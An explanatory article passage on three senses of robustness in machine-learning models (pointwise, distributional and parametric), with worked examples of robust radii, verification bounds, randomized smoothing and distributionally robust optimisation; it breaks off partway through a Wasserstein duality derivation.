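# Pointwise, Distributional and Parametric Robustness of Learned Models

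## What are the three senses in which a learned model can be robust?

A trained model is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when something changes. Pointwise robustness concerns changes to a single input, such as noise in a photograph or a few pixels that someone has altered on purpose. Distributional robustness concerns changes to the population of inputs, as when a hospital buys new cameras and all its images differ somewhat from those on which the model learned. Parametric robustness concerns changes to the numbers stored inside the model, which can occur when a memory chip develops a fault or somebody retrains the model. The three names come from separate literatures and do not form an established taxonomy.

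Failures of each kind have been recorded or concern the people who certify systems. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a model that graded diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists but, in a field study in Thailand, could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. They also cite a coloured patch that disabled the visual flow system of self-driving cars when placed in a scene. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists ways a model's stored numbers can change: attackers flipping bits in memory, radiation faults in avionics and space electronics, device variation in analog chips, and rounding to make the model smaller.

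### Classifiers, losses and threat models

A classifier is a function that assigns a label f(x; θ) to each input x. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The parameters θ, also called weights, are numbers learned during training that determine what the model computes. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and output the label with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores.

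The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model does on an input x whose correct label is y. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Inputs and labels follow a probability distribution P, and the expected loss R(θ, P) is the average of ℓ over P. Under the 0–1 loss, the expected loss is the error rate.

A norm measures the size of a change. The L₂ norm is the change's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate, so an L∞ limit for an image lets every pixel change at once, each by up to that limit. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) allowed each pixel to change by up to 20 on a scale from 0 to 255.

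The claim that a model is robust has a definite meaning only if it comes with a threat model, which specifies what may change, by how much, and whether chance or an adversary picks the change.

### Target, modifier, domain, tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote, two philosophers of science, noticed that "robustness" appears in the index of none of three standard machine-learning textbooks, although researchers use the word constantly. Their remedy is a general scheme with four slots. The target is the thing that should stay stable. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every m in the domain,

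d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α,

where d measures how far apart two values of the target are, α is the tolerance, and "do(M = m)" is the notation of causal inference for setting M to the value m by intervention.

Freiesleben and Grote's running example is a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The target might be the model's accuracy in use, and the modifier might be the distribution of images. The domain might be the X-ray machines that a hospital could plausibly own, and the tolerance might be a loss of two percentage points. The domain has to be limited because the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory imply that every model's performance drops on some distributions.

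The causal wording may seem excessive for a classifier, which is a mathematical function. The two philosophers partly concede this, allowing that a causal description is more than is needed where only a functional dependence connects modifier and target. In the formulas below, "do" can be read as plain substitution.

The scheme bounds the change from a starting state, so a model that errs 40 per cent of the time counts as robust if it keeps erring at that rate whatever happens. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance under the training conditions as a precondition for any useful analysis of robustness.

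### The three definitions

Pointwise robustness has the prediction at one input as its target and that input as its modifier. The classifier is pointwise robust at x with budget ε if

f(x′; θ) = f(x; θ) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The tolerance is zero, so the label must not change at all. The robust radius at x is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label, and it is usually intractable to compute exactly for a neural network. The definition applies to a particular x because no classifier that uses more than one label can be robust in this way everywhere. Some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between two labels. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reviews this argument, which Leino and co-workers made.

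In distributional robustness the target is the expected loss and the modifier is the distribution. Let U be a set of distributions around a reference distribution P, the ambiguity set. The model is distributionally robust over U if

sup R(θ, Q) ≤ τ, with Q ranging over U.

The supremum, "sup", is the worst case, or the value that the worst cases approach. A common choice of U is every Q within a fixed distance of P, for instance the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least movement of probability mass needed to turn one distribution into the other. Wang and Wang (2022) explain in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* that if U is too small, it may leave out the distribution the model is used on, so the bound may not hold there, while a very large U gives a bound far above the true loss.

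For parametric robustness the inputs keep their distribution and the parameters move:

sup R(θ + Δθ, P) ≤ τ, with Δθ ranging over all changes with ‖Δθ‖ ≤ δ.

Robustness to a parameter change Δθ can be defined by expected loss, or by requiring the prediction at a given x to hold for every allowed Δθ. Wurm varies inputs and parameters together, requiring the output to lie in a safe region B for every θ in a set W and every x in a set A. His W is typically a box, in which each stored number has its own tolerance, because hardware faults are local.

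The definitions differ in what they constrain as well as in what they allow to vary. The pointwise condition does not depend on the correct label, so a classifier that always answers "cat" satisfies it at every input and for every ε, even though it is useless. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, postulate that robustness and accuracy are separate properties and that a constant classifier is maximally robust. The distributional condition bounds a loss, so it does depend on the correct labels, and the constant classifier fails it if U contains a distribution with too few cats.

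A simple inequality in the same paper connects the two properties. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of inputs, and a random perturbation changes the true label in 1 per cent of cases and the model's answer in 3 per cent. Accuracy on the perturbed inputs is then at least 95 − 1 − 3 = 91 per cent, a bound that can't be derived from the stability figure alone.

### One classifier, two inputs

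A classifier with two weights is enough to show how the three senses differ. It outputs +1 when 3x₁ + 4x₂ is positive and −1 otherwise. Two example inputs are (2, 1) and (20, 10), both with correct label +1.

At (2, 1) the score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. The L₂ distance from an input to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5, so here it is 10/5 = 2. The nearest boundary input in this norm is (0.8, −0.6). The L∞ distance is the score divided by 3 + 4 = 7, or about 1.43. A budget of 1.5 is therefore safe at (2, 1) if it limits the L₂ norm and unsafe if it limits the L∞ norm, so a quoted radius is of little use without its norm.

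We can also hold the input fixed and change the weights. The score is a sum of products of weights and coordinates, so the same calculation applies with their roles exchanged. The smallest weight change that brings the score to zero has a length equal to the score divided by the length of the input. At (2, 1), that is 10/√5, or about 4.47. This change turns the weights (3, 4) into (−1, 2), and the score becomes −2 + 2 = 0.

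| Input | Score | L₂ distance to the boundary | L∞ distance to the boundary | Smallest weight change that flips the label (L₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 2 | 1.43 | 4.47 |
| (20, 10) | 100 | 20 | 14.3 | 4.47 |

The input (20, 10) lies ten times as far from the boundary, yet it is no more robust to weight changes. Its score is ten times as large, but so are the coordinates that multiply the weights, and the two effects cancel. The new weights (−1, 2) flip both inputs. The classifier's predictions also don't determine the value 4.47, because doubling both weights doubles it without changing any label.

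For the distributional sense, let P put half its mass on each input. If every input may move by at most 1.5 in L₂ norm, neither can reach the boundary, and the worst-case error is zero. If 1.5 instead limits the average movement, moving the mass at (2, 1) by 2 adds only ½ · 2 = 1 to the average and raises the error to 50 per cent. The remaining 0.5 is enough to move another 2.5 per cent of the total mass from (20, 10) across the boundary, 20 units away, for a worst case of 52.5 per cent. The error is higher under the average limit because some of the mass can move farther than 1.5 if the rest moves less.

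Averaging pointwise results over P does not capture this, because each input still has its own budget. Bastani and colleagues define two useful averages of this kind. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose robust radius is at most ε, and adversarial severity is the mean radius among those inputs. With ε = 2.5 and L₂ distances (they used L∞), the example has a frequency of one half and a severity of 2.

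All these numbers assume the worst possible change, whether an adversary or bad luck produces it. A random change is less likely to alter the label. A point drawn uniformly from the disc of radius 2.5 around (2, 1) lands beyond the boundary about 5.2 per cent of the time, whereas an adversary who can choose any point in the disc always succeeds. Tibo and colleagues cover both cases with one formula, which starts from the probability that a random perturbation of x keeps its label. For the random case, one averages that probability over inputs. For the adversarial case, one counts only the inputs at which it equals 1, which under mild conditions means that every x′ in the ball keeps the label.

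Researchers who work with random changes want the milder kind of statement. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes "probabilistic robustness" for settings without an adversary. It requires that the network violate robustness with probability at most ε for a random pair of nearby inputs from the input distribution. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, gave a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on a network's mean squared error for a given amount of noise. The measure needs no access to the network's internals. Whether such properties count as robustness depends partly on the definition. Freiesleben and Grote hold that robustness treats every state in the domain equally, and that weighting states by their likelihood belongs to uncertainty quantification.

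### Parameters are not just another input

Inputs and weights are nearly interchangeable in a single layer, as in the example, but not in a network with two layers. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight u and then by a weight v. The output vux is a constant times x if only x varies, but it contains a product of two unknowns if u and v vary.

Wurm shows that verification becomes much harder when the weights can vary. For networks whose nodes only form weighted sums, with no nonlinearity, the standard verification questions about inputs are linear programs, which computers solve efficiently. Once the weights may vary within boxes, deciding whether some allowed setting drives the output into a forbidden region is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The problem remains this hard with narrower boxes, even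 if they shrink as the network grows. He concludes that today's exact verifiers, which treat weights as constants, cannot be extended to certify a model against faults in its parameters by adding the parameters as extra variables.

This is a worst-case result, and particular networks may be much easier. The proof also relies on weights that the network uses in two places, as in every convolutional layer. The question is open for a network that uses each weight once, with a separate tolerance for each weight.

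### Where the names come from

"Pointwise robustness" has the clearest origin. Bastani and colleagues formalised it in 2016 but acknowledged that the idea was older, since earlier work on adversarial examples had already searched for the smallest change that flips a label. They used the term for the smallest ε at which the condition fails, which is the robust radius defined above. Later surveys, including *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), adopted this definition. "Local robustness" is a near-synonym. Wang and colleagues trace it through several papers and an ISO standard that contrasts it with "global" robustness over the whole input space. They find no agreed definition of global robustness.

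"Distributional" comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses a decision to minimise the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. In learning, the decision is the choice of θ. The supremum given above is the inner maximisation of this min–max problem, with θ fixed. Wang and Wang wrote in 2022 that "distributional robustness" was widely used but had no quantitative definition, and they proposed a measure.

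"Parametric" is the least settled of the three terms. Researchers more often speak of weight perturbation, as in *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), which analyses how norm-bounded changes to the weights affect the margin and the gap between training and test performance. Wurm writes of parameter-space uncertainty. In the philosophy of computer simulation, Boge uses "inverse parametric robustness" to mean the insensitivity of parameter values to changing conditions of use, which makes the parameters the target of robustness rather than the modifier, as they are here.

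Surveys mostly separate adversarial from non-adversarial robustness instead of using these three senses. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) call robustness ill-defined but define it generally as the insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculated parameters, which is close to the parametric sense. Their two main branches, however, are robustness to adversarial and to natural perturbations, both described in terms of inputs. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) adopt Freiesleben and Grote's scheme but restrict the modifier to input data, and they also separate adversarial from non-adversarial robustness. Wang and colleagues follow a German standard in contrasting adversarial robustness with corruption robustness. They note that current standards tend to classify faults inside a system under "fault tolerance", though some researchers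 also treat tolerance of such faults as robustness.

The adversarial–natural division sorts changes by whether an attacker chooses them, and the division into pointwise, distributional and parametric sorts them by what changes. A parametric change, for example, can be adversarial or natural, because either an attacker or radiation can flip a bit in the memory that holds the weights.

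## When is a prediction robust at a single input?

In symbols, the robust radius of a classifier f at an input x is, as Bastani and colleagues write it,

ρ(f, x) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

The infimum, "inf", is the smallest ε that qualifies or, if there is no smallest, the value that the qualifying ones approach from above. For a linear classifier, a single division gives the radius, as in the two-weight example. No such formula exists for neural networks in general, and trying every input in the ball is infeasible. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 coordinates. Even a search that only moved each coordinate fully up or fully down would have to check 2³⁰⁷² images. Researchers therefore work with an upper bound and a lower bound on the radius.

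### Constant predictions and correct ones

The radius does not depend on the true label, so a network that classifies a handwritten 3 as an 8 may have a large radius at that input. Robust accuracy does take the label into account. It is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change of size at most ε. Suppose a network classifies 90 per cent of inputs correctly, and 20 per cent of inputs have a radius of at most ε. Robust accuracy is 80 per cent if all the errors are among those fragile inputs, and 70 per cent if none are.

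Definitions differ on how to treat misclassified inputs. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, use the "critical ε", the largest change to an input under which the prediction provably stays correct. For their main set of networks, they analyse it only on inputs that the network classified correctly before any change. They note that some researchers also exclude misclassified inputs from robust accuracy, which makes the figure higher.

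Correctness throughout the ball also assumes that every input in it has the same true label. Bastani and colleagues wanted changes too small to affect how people classify an image, so they limited the changes to 20 brightness levels. If a ball is large enough to contain images with different true labels, a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere in the ball will misclassify some of them.

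### Bounds from above and below

An attack is a search for a nearby input that the model labels differently. If it finds one at distance d, the radius is at most d. If it finds none, the radius may still be small, because a better search might have succeeded. A certificate is a proof that the model labels no input within distance r differently, so the radius is at least r. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that the radius is smaller than r, since the method may have been too crude.

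A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows both kinds of bound. Each hidden unit applies the function ReLU(z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), output = h₂ − h₁.

The label is "yes" if the output is positive and "no" otherwise. At the input (1, 0.5), the hidden units equal 0.5 and 1.5, so the output is 1. Each input coordinate may change by up to ε, an L∞ limit.

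Near (1, 0.5) both hidden units are positive, and the output simplifies to (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. An attack that follows the gradient of the output therefore changes only x₂, lowering it. At (1, 0) the output reaches zero and the label changes, so the radius is at most 0.5. An attack that varied only x₁ would have to reach x₁ = −0.5, a distance of 1.5, before the label changed. Both distances are valid upper bounds, but someone who ran only the second attack could not tell that its bound was three times too large.

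Interval bounds work from below. They replace each number in the calculation with a range that is sure to contain it:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε, so h₁ is at most 0.5 + 2ε.
- x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.5 − 2ε and 1.5 + 2ε, so h₂ is at least 1.5 − 2ε.
- The output is therefore at least (1.5 − 2ε) − (0.5 + 2ε) = 1 − 4ε.

This is positive only for ε below 0.25, half of the true radius. The bound loses precision in the final subtraction, which combines the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁. The lowest h₂ requires the lowest x₁ and the highest h₁ requires the highest x₁, so no single input produces both. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence between the two units, and in a deep network such losses of precision can build up from layer to layer.

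Linear bound propagation keeps more of the dependence by bounding each hidden unit with a linear function of the inputs. For ε up to 0.25, x₁ − x₂ can't be negative, so both units are exactly linear and the output is at least 1 − 2ε. For larger ε, the first unit can be positive or zero, so its graph has a kink, and a straight line joining the two ends of the graph bounds it from above. The output is then at least 1.25 − 3ε, which is positive for ε up to about 0.417.

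Splitting the problem into two cases closes the remaining gap. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is at least 1 − 2ε. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is zero and the output is at least 1.5 − 2ε. Both lower bounds are positive for every ε below 0.5, the value at which the gradient attack succeeded.

| Method at the input (1, 0.5) | Result for the robust radius |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | at least 0.25 |
| Linear bounds | at least 0.417 |
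| Linear bounds with one split | at least 0.5 |
| Gradient attack | at most 0.5 |
| Attack on x₁ only | at most 1.5 |

### Exact verification and its cost

A complete verifier that runs to the end either proves the property or produces a counterexample. Many verifiers of this kind use branch and bound, in which they compute bounds, split a case whose bounds are too loose, and repeat. The toy network needed one split, but a network with n undecided units may need as many as 2ⁿ cases. A verifier can also write each ReLU as an either-or constraint and pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. Such problems are NP-hard in general, although Bosman and colleagues point out that commercial solvers finish many of them in reasonable time.

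Bastani and colleagues avoided checking every combination of hidden-unit states by fixing each unit in the state, on or off, that it has at x. In the region where those states hold, the network is linear, and a linear program finds the nearest input at which the second-ranked label becomes the prediction. A closer input with a different label may lie outside the region, so the distance found is an upper bound on the true minimum, as it is for any attack. On a small network for handwritten digits, the program initially took more than two minutes per image. Having the solver add constraints only when a trial solution broke them cut this to about 1.5 seconds.

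A complete verifier usually answers a yes-or-no question about one value of ε. To find a radius, Bosman and colleagues use a form of binary search that tests several values at once and stops any run that another's answer has made unnecessary. The spacing of the trial values leaves a gap between the largest change found to be safe and the smallest found to be harmful, although in theory the two are effectively equal. Runs that exhaust their time or memory widen this gap.

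Developers of verifiers have compared their programs in a yearly competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, came first. It had also won in 2024, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third. A deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack and then tries linear bounds, without splitting, came ninth.

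The 2026 report also shows that some inputs remain unresolved even for networks trained for certifiable robustness. Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit. The last column below adds the unresolved share to the certified share to give the highest robust accuracy that the results allow.

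| CIFAR-10 network and L∞ budget | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Unresolved (%) | Robust accuracy lies between (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04 and 72.62 |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28 and 74.61 |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49 and 36.83 |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60 and 35.92 |

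At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but the ranges overlap, so it could be the more robust of the two and just harder to verify. Moving to the larger budget lowers ordinary accuracy from around 84 per cent to 57.

A proof of robustness may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the computer rounds its results. In earlier competitions, the judges accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could in principle make two contradictory answers both correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the allowed region, and it refutes another tool's proof only if a fixed reference program reproduces the failure with no tolerance.

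Verifiers can also contain bugs. After the 2024 competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou, which had placed third, was unsound on one set of image problems. Its commercial solver could report that no counterexample existed where counterexamples were expected. The organisers now include problems with known answers, including networks that encode random logic formulas, half of which are satisfiable.

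### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Bosman and colleagues state plainly that current verifiers do not scale to the largest networks, which have billions of parameters. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box and certifying a different classifier built from it. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x and outputs the label that f is most likely to return. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every input within an L₂ distance of

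(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability of about 0.9. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof uses the overlap between the noise distributions around x and x + δ. If δ is short, they largely coincide, so the label probabilities can't change abruptly. For a given pA, the worst case is that the inputs labelled A fill a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). By the same argument, the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). These two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ is the radius in the formula. For a linear classifier with two labels, the inputs labelled A do fill a half-space, so the formula gives the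 exact radius. At the input (2, 1) of the two-weight example, this radius is 2 for every σ.

For a neural network, pA has to be estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If f returns A on all of 1,000 noisy copies, then pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If f returns A on all of 10,000 copies, the certified radius rises only to 1.60.

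The method also needs a base classifier that recognises noisy images, which usually takes special training. The certificate applies to g and doesn't cover f when it is used without the noise. It also measures changes in the L₂ norm, and a change spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates has a large L₂ length even if it is slight in each. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an L₂ radius of 0.64 guarantees safety against L∞ changes only up to 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255.

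### From one radius to a test set

Adversarial frequency (the share of inputs with a radius of at most ε) and severity (the mean radius of those inputs) summarize the radii of individual inputs across a whole network. Lower frequency is better, as is higher severity, because the failures then lie farther from those inputs. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency usually more important and use severity to distinguish between networks with similar frequencies.

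An attack overestimates radii and so underestimates frequency, by an amount that depends on the attack. Bastani and colleagues compared three attacks on LeNet, a small network for the handwritten digits of MNIST, with ε set to 20 brightness levels. A one-step attack that moves every pixel up or down by the full ε, according to the sign of the gradient, found one adversarial example among 10,000 test images. L-BFGS, an earlier optimisation method, gave a frequency of 1.32 per cent, and Bastani and colleagues' own linear program gave 7.15 per cent. The true frequency may be higher.

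They then used the two stronger attacks for adversarial training, in which the training set includes inputs altered so as to cause errors.

| LeNet version | Frequency measured with L-BFGS (%) | Frequency measured with the linear program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 7.15 |
| After two rounds of training on L-BFGS examples | 0.99 | 6.97 |
| After two rounds of training on linear-program examples | 1.12 | 5.03 |

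Training on L-BFGS examples cut the frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but by less than 3 per cent when measured with the linear program, because the network had overfitted to the L-BFGS attack. Training on the linear program's examples lowered the L-BFGS measurement by about 15 per cent and the linear program's by about 30 per cent. On a larger network for CIFAR-10, one round of training lowered the frequency only from 61.5 to 59.6 per cent.

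The same failure appears in recent work with larger budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-100 using AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. At a budget of 8/255, a network trained on fast one-step attacks with added noise had 22.68 per cent accuracy, close to the 23.78 per cent of a network trained on slower many-step attacks. Testing only at that budget would have missed the first network's collapse at 32/255, where its accuracy fell to zero and the second network's fell to 4.13 per cent.

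RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores every model with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Using the same attack on every model makes the scores comparable, and a combination is harder to overfit than a single attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list, which uses a budget of 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that WideResNet-94-16, a very large network by Bartoldson and co-workers, ranks first on that list. The scores are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, whereas the certified accuracies in the competition report are lower bounds, so the two should not be ranked together.

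Robust accuracy at a single ε also hides how widely the radii vary. Two networks can have the same robust accuracy even if most inputs barely pass in one and pass easily in the other. Bosman and colleagues therefore study the whole distribution of critical ε values. For 11 of 12 MNIST networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve, so many radii are small and a few are many times larger. The test can only find evidence against this distribution, so the result does not confirm it.

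If the log-normal description holds, adversarial frequency depends strongly on ε. For a network whose radii have a median of 0.02 and whose log radii have a standard deviation of 0.5, the adversarial frequency is 8 per cent at ε = 0.01, 50 per cent at 0.02 and 92 per cent at 0.04.

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between training and test images, so the networks' robustness was not limited to the examples they had trained on. Images with a large radius in one network tended to have a large radius in others, with exceptions, though this tendency was less clear on test images. Adversarial training improved the distributions in most cases, but most of the resulting distributions were not log-normal. For several networks on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions.

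### When most of the ball is enough

When nobody is choosing the worst change, it may be enough that most of the ball is safe. In the two-weight example, about 95 per cent of the disc around (2, 1) kept the label. Estimating this share takes little computation. If n random points from the ball all keep the label, the unsafe share is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the network. Three thousand such points lower the bound to 0.1 per cent. Some entrants in the 2026 verification competition offer similar statistical guarantees for networks too large for their exact methods, and *PRBench* (2025) is a standard benchmark for probabilistic robustness.

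In high dimensions, robustness to random noise is a much weaker requirement than robustness to an adversary. For example, if a linear classifier has 3,072 input coordinates and an input lies at distance 1 from the boundary, an adversary needs a change of length 1 to reach the boundary. A change of length 10 in a random direction typically moves the input only about 10/√3072, or 0.18, toward or away from the boundary, and crosses it less than once in ten million tries. Testing with random noise would therefore rate this input as highly robust at ten times the distance at which an attack succeeds.

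The error bound of Levene and Harris covers a whole data set instead of a single ball. They choose a bound that holds with 95 per cent probability, scale the Gaussian noise to the spread of each input feature, and express the bound as a multiple of the error without noise. For an MNIST network with noise on every pixel, the multiple reached 2 at a noise level of about 0.15. For a network that predicts heart disease, it was just under 2 at a level of 1, the highest they tried. Because the measure averages over the data, it can be low even if a few inputs fail under slight noise.

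The comparison of data sets also needs care. The overall index ranks a network that predicts cancer deaths as the most robust of five, although its error doubled at the lowest noise level, about 0.05. The index first rescales every error curve to the same height, so it measures how early each curve rises relative to its own maximum, not how large the errors become.

### Do small balls matter for safety?

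Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) doubt that pointwise robustness helps to show that a real system is safe. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, they looked for evidence that could support the safety case of a self-driving vehicle, but could not identify a claim in such a case that pointwise robustness would support.

Their main complaint is that a small ball describes an unrealistic attacker, one who is given a particular image and must alter it so slightly that no human would notice. Few attackers work under that restriction. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover the sign. Bloomfield and colleagues report that in 2018 Gilmer, Goodfellow and co-workers could not find a compelling example in which the attacker needed the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original. Goodfellow had helped to invent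 the one-step gradient attack, so this concession came from within the field.

They also object to the ball because no choice of ε makes it match what people see. Images at the same distance from an original can look almost identical to it or plainly different. A certificate also covers only the neighbourhoods of the tested inputs, and nobody can list in advance everything a car's camera will record.

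Pointwise results can be partly extended to future inputs. Adversarial frequency on a random sample estimates the frequency in the population the sample came from, just as test accuracy estimates accuracy. Bosman and colleagues found that radii are distributed similarly on training and test images, which is consistent with this. If the car meets inputs from a different population, the estimate no longer applies, and the pointwise figures give no guarantee about those inputs.

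The bounding methods don't require a ball of pixel changes, so one reply to the complaint about the ball is to certify other regions. The 2026 competition has several examples. One set of problems covers every image that a generative model can produce by slanting a given digit within set limits. In another set, the designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted each rewording to a list of 30 numbers, and asked for a constant label on the smallest box containing all the lists. These regions come closer to changes that matter, but each depends on another model being right, and a rewording that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box.

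The regions can also remain very small. In the competition's camera-motion problems, a typical movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. No robot's camera is that steady, so the objection largely holds for vision.

Proofs about a network bear more directly on safety claims when the system has few inputs and a written specification. The competition includes ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network takes five inputs describing the aircraft's state, and the properties to verify are requirements on its advice over whole ranges of states. Another set of problems requires proof that a controller meets a safety condition at every point of a bounded state space with two to six dimensions. Bloomfield and colleagues thought useful properties might be found for planning components, but doubted that vision systems could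 ever be verified against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety.

For vision, a small radius is more informative than a large one. If an imperceptible change alters the label, the network does not separate the classes as people do, whether or not an attacker would exploit it. Robustness within a large radius rules out this defect but does not test the case of the covered stop sign.

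## What does it mean to be robust over a distribution of inputs?

Ordinary training seeks parameters θ with a low average loss on one distribution P. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead seeks the θ with the lowest worst-case loss over the ambiguity set U:

min over θ of sup E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)], with Q ranging over U.

Here z = (x, y) is an input with its label, and E_Q is the average when z follows Q.

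The choice of U depends on which changes the designer expects. For a model that grades eye disease from photographs, three possible changes each suggest a different kind of set. New cameras would change the photographs themselves. An older patient population would make some kinds of photograph more common without creating new kinds. If one clinic started to send more patients, each clinic's share of the data would change, but the mix of patients within each clinic would stay the same.

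| Ambiguity set | How Q may differ from P | A shift outside the set |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein ball | Inputs move, within a limit on the total movement | Cameras so different that the images move too far |
| f-divergence ball | Existing inputs gain or lose weight | Images of a kind that never occurs under P |
| Group mixtures | Known groups change their proportions | A change within a group, or a new group |

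An ambiguity set can also account for limited data. Nobody knows P exactly, so training uses a sample of n examples, and Wang and Wang describe balls centred on that sample. A ball that only has to cover sampling error can shrink as n grows. Protection against new cameras needs a ball of fixed size, because collecting more old photographs doesn't solve that problem.

### The Wasserstein distance and its dual

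A transport plan M specifies how much probability mass goes from each z to each z′. Let c(z′, z) be the cost of moving one unit of mass from z to z′. The cheapest way to turn P into Q costs

W_c(P, Q) = inf E_M[c(z′, z)], with M ranging over the plans that turn P into Q.

The Wasserstein distance of order p uses the p-th power of the distance as its cost and takes the p-th root at the end:

W_p(P, Q) = (inf E_M[‖z′ − z‖ᵖ])^(1/p).

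Order 1 limits the average distance moved. Order 2 limits the root-mean-square distance, which gives long moves more weight. As the order p approaches infinity, only the longest move counts. Researchers usually treat a change of label as an infinite distance, so only inputs can move.

In the two-weight example, with half the mass 2 units from the boundary and half 20 units away, an order-1 budget of 1.5 allowed a worst-case error of 52.5 per cent. With order 2, the squared budget is 2.25. Moving the nearer half across the boundary uses ½ · 2² = 2. The remaining 0.25 can move 0.25/20², or about 0.06 per cent, of the total mass from the farther input across it, so the worst-case error is about 50.06 per cent.

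Finding the worst Q directly requires searching every distribution in the ball. Duality replaces this with a separate search at each input and one extra number, a penalty λ per unit of movement. Here, ρ is the movement budget, not the robust radius, for which Bastani and colleagues used the same letter.

1. Choosing a Q in the ball amounts to choosing a transport plan with an average cost of at most ρ. The aim is to maximise the average loss at the destinations, E_M[ℓ(z′)].
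2. Every plan within the budget has ρ − E_M[c(z′, z)] ≥ 0. Adding λ times this amount, for any λ ≥ 0, can't lower the total, so E_M[ℓ(z′)] ≤ λρ + E_M[ℓ(z′) − λc(z′, z)].
3. No shared budget remains on the right-hand side, so each z can have its own best destination. Let φ_λ(z) be the supremum of ℓ(z′) − λc(z′, z) over all z′. Then the worst-case loss is at most λρ + E_P[φ_λ(z)].
4. This holds for every λ ≥ 0, so it also holds for the λ that gives the lowest bound.

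The bound turns out to be exact:

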